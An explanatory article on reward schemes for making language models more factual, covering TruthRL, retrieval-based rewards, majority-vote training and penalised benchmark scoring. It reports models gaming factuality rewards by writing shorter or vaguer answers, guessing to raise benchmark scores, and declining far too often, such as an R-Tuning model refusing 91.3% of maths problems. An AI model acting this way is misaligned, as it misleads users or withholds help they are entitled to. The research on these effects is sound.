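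| Average right / wrong claims per text | Before | Confidence reward | Wikipedia reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.6 / 2.9 | 14.8 / 3.8 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 17.1 / 2.0 |
| Llama-1, medicine | 10.8 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| Llama-2, medicine | 11.8 / 6.8 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 |

The confidence reward raised the share of correct claims in Llama-1's biographies from 57% to 78%, but mostly by making the biographies shorter. They contained about half as many claims as before, and three fewer correct ones. The Wikipedia reward removed a similar number of errors and increased the number of correct claims in all four rows. Since the test subjects were new, the extra correct claims probably came from facts the models had already stored.

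Only the Llama-1 rows show a model trained on its own confidence, because Llama-1 also supplied the confidence scores for Llama-2. Using FActScore for both training and testing might have inflated the Wikipedia results. But human checkers also found that the share of correct claims in Llama-1's biographies rose from 58% to 85%.

### Fewer errors or more knowledge?

More recent experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a numerical reward. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to one question and calculates for each

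advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A further term, the *KL penalty*, discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) based the reward on reference answers. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. For comparison, they also trained models with a binary reward that treated "I don't know" as wrong. They trained on one set of questions and tested on that set and three others.

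Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, checked responses against retrieved web pages instead. A response earned a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between it and the pages, and 0 otherwise. A response of "I don't know" therefore earned 1, because it contradicts nothing.

The table shows closed-book results for both. The TruthRL rows are averages over the four sets of questions.

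| Model and questions | Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | No training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | No training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| | Two-way | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
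| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | No training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22% |
| | Retrieval | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | No training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49% |
| | Retrieval | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 61% |

The two-way reward produced more right answers, but also more wrong ones, because the models almost stopped declining to answer. Their accuracy on the questions they answered hardly changed, so most of the gain in right answers may come from guessing. The three-way and retrieval rewards greatly reduced wrong answers and slightly reduced right ones.

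Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested whether training had changed the model's knowledge, by telling it to answer every question. Accuracy hardly changed after training, going from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. Training had therefore changed when the model answered, with almost no effect on what it could recall.

Under the retrieval reward, a model could earn the maximum by declining every question. The KL penalty discourages this. In theory, the model that best balances reward against the penalty gives each response its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled to add up to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty. Right answers and refusals earn the same reward, so they keep their original ratio, while wrong answers almost vanish. A model that was right on 60% of tries, wrong on 35% and declined on 5% would end up right on 92% and decline on 8%. One that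 was wrong on 95% and declined on 5% would almost always decline.

Training can help more when the model has documents to read. With retrieved text in the prompt, training with the two-way reward raised the share of all questions Llama answered correctly from 37.7% to 52.2%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted from 41% to 52%. The documents supplied the facts, and the model apparently became better at using them.

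Training a model to reproduce reference answers can make it less accurate. When Wei and colleagues did this with Llama, its closed-book accuracy on the test questions fell from 32.1% to 24.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. They suggest that training on answers a model doesn't know encourages it to make claims beyond its knowledge. Training can still add facts, since Davidson and colleagues showed that models can learn invented facts from repeated sentences.

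Replacing those answers with "I don't know" prevents this but can make a model too cautious. The researchers used a method called R-Tuning to make this replacement for every question that Llama had failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting model declined 46.6% of the test questions, about as many as the model trained with the three-way reward, but answered only 19.9% correctly, compared with 31.0% for the three-way model. On school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3%, compared with only 2.7% for the three-way model.

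### How rewarding agreement can entrench an error

A developer without reference answers or documents can instead reward a model's answers for agreeing with each other. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that match the majority.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Kazakhstan answers "Almaty" on 60% of tries and the correct "Astana" on 40%, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. Over five rounds, Almaty's share rises to 75%, 86%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Before training, ten answers would all be "Almaty" less than 1% of the time, so a self-consistency check would usually catch the error. After five rounds, all ten would be "Almaty" 81% of the time, and the check would usually miss it.

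If Astana had started at 60%, the same training would have made the model right 98% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy on the training questions therefore cannot rise above the accuracy of the most likely answers. In the *Inside-Out* experiment, the most common answer was right barely more often than the usual single answer, so this kind of training would have improved accuracy very little.

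*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that Shafayat and colleagues found that majority-vote training improved a model at first, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own labels. These studies concern reasoning problems, and the results may differ for isolated facts.

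The confidence reward used by Tian and colleagues is the closest case involving facts, because it also measures agreement. It mostly reduced errors, but the researchers calculated the scores only once, before training. An answer's score therefore could not rise as the model gave that answer more often, which does happen in online training.

One remedy is to reward variety, so that the model keeps producing several answers. But *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* proves that a method that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. If the model favors "Almaty" as the capital of Kazakhstan, such a method can keep "Astana" among the samples but can't make it more probable than "Almaty". Correcting a wrong majority answer requires other evidence, so *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to votes that an outside tool supports.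 In this example, the tool could be a search engine.

Wrong votes don't always spoil the training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that their effect depends on whether the errors in a batch of questions have something in common. If they don't, they may largely cancel out, and the model can still improve at a general skill such as reasoning. This helps less with isolated facts, because getting better at other questions doesn't teach the model which city is the capital.

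### Short, vague and irrelevant answers

Training on a factual reward can also raise a model's score while making its answers worse. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a text with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, while one with five claims has a 77% chance. A reward given only when every claim is right therefore favours short texts.

When Chen, Asai and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. In the main experiment, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had removed mostly errors.

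Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe another problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers tried to prevent such answers with a reward made of three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ·log(1 + *F*) + μ·*B*.

*F* is the number of supported claims, and *T* is the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

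The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
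| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The judge ranked the answers from the model with the highest precision lowest, because that model had added true but general statements with little relevance to the question. Rewarding relevance lowered precision by a few points and made the answers slightly better than the original model's. No people checked the claims or compared the answers, so all the evidence comes from automated evaluation.

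Rewarding precision alone cut the average number of claims from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose. The "+ 1" in the formula may have discouraged very short answers, because a single true claim scores 1/2, while nine true claims score 9/10.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, so a scoring rule that rewards guessing can undo the effects of abstention training. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess never scores less than "I don't know". More capable models would face the same incentive, because some questions, such as those about unpublished birthdays, will always be unanswerable.

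Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrate this. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. When the researchers told both models that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

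Their alternative is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

An answer's expected score is positive only if the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With *t* = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a misprint.) At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline.

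Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a self-consistency check, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. On ordinary questions, the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

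### Choosing a penalty for training

The same rule explains what happened when Wei and colleagues varied *a*, the reward for declining. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of being right. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows Llama's results on the CRAG questions with retrieved documents.

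| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the removed answers were right. That is what the rule predicts for answers with confidence between 50% and 75%, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from two separately trained models.

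Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If each wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does better. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a method called Reinforced Hesitation handles different penalties by training a separate model for each one.

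Some newer methods adjust the reward for declining to the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) sets it to 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly, so declining is rewarded most on questions the model always gets wrong. This doubles the difference in reward between answering and declining, but the threshold is still 50%, because the expected reward for answering, 2*p* − 1, exceeds 1 − 2*p* only when *p* is above one half. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search, uses a similar rule with the same basic threshold, then adjusts the reward if the model declines too often or too rarely.

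GRPO complicates all such rules because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose a group contains seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". If a wrong answer scores −1 and a refusal scores 0, the refusal has an advantage of about 2.6. The advantage is the same if a wrong answer scores −9, so in groups like this the size of the penalty doesn't change how strongly training favours declining.

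*KARL* (2026) finds that such groups dominate when models learn to abstain, and that a fixed three-way reward can make models decline far too often early in training. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal to start answering again. The TruthRL models still answered many questions, so this collapse is not inevitable.

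*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. The paper favours rewarding right answers together with accurate statements of confidence, so that the user can choose a threshold afterwards.

### Have benchmarks adopted penalties?

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from leaderboards they consulted in June 2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, so it may also reward guessing.

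Some tests of factual knowledge now follow part of the proposal. AA-Omniscience's net score, which Anthropic reports for its own models, is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and so to a confidence threshold of 50%. Epoch AI also states the scoring rule in its instructions for SimpleQA Verified, but with a penalty of zero.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that includes one is less like ordinary use. The right threshold also depends on the stakes, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift can do more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. They still want penalties for errors in mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests programming. If only a few specialised tests penalise errors, a model that learns to decline to answer will do better on those and worse on the many that count only right answers.
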